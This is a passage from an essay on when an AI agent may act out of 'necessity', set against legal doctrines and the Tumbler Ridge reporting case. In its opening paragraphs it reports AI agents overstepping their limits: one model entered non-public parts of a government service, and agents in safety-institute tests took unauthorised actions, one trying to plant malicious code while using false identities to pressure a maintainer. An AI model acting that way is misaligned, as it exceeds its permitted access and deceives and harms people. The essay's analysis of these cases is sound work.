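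An AI agent may mistake an obstacle to its task for an emergency, and this is the objection that most directly concerns the word "necessity". Mint describes an OpenAI model that had trouble finding public statistics it was researching and got into non-public parts of an Australian government service. Eurasia Review reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The tests allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale. In one run an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

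Getting round an obstacle may have been necessary for the task, but nobody was in danger. The High Court of Australia made the same distinction in the *Mangola* case, where the ship had to leave Batavia but not for the sake of the flour. A simple way to apply this distinction to software is to ask whether the harm would go away if the agent gave up its task. If the model had stopped looking for the statistics, its user would have lacked some figures, whereas the firm's backups will disappear whatever the agent was supposed to be doing that night.

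### The harm of standing by

All these objections favour doing less, which can also lead to deaths. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. Geist writes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the company had not considered the danger imminent and credible enough to report under its own rules.

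Neither doctrine quite fits this case. A provider that reports its user to the police is protecting other people, usually against the user's wishes, so it is not managing the user's affairs. But the case does show that a strict threshold can lead a provider to miss a serious threat. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Under the new criteria, it would report the same account. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI's chief executive apologised publicly for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* (2026).

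OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still describes the rule as notifying the police, after a more detailed investigation, of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many referrals were justified and how many dangerous users the company missed.

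*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law that would require providers to report clear threats, and for an independent body of experts to decide difficult cases. It concedes that such a law might not have resolved Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent. Geist would prefer more transparency to having chatbots report to the police. Under the doctrines, the expert body would have an advantage because it puts a better-placed person between the software and the police. But it helps only if it can answer quickly, and a few hours may be too long.

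Alerts to people close to the user can also come too late. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* reports that when the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, the chatbot often warned parents late or not at all about conversations concerning suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The threshold for telling a parent or a chosen contact should be much lower than the threshold for calling the police, because a missed warning can be fatal, while a false alarm to a parent causes worry and awkwardness.

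The same is true on the firm's servers at 3 a.m. An agent that may only read files has to let the job run, but it can call the engineer again, then her deputy, then the head of the department and everyone else on the staff list. The firm would be very unlikely to complain afterwards that the agent had told too many people about the backups.
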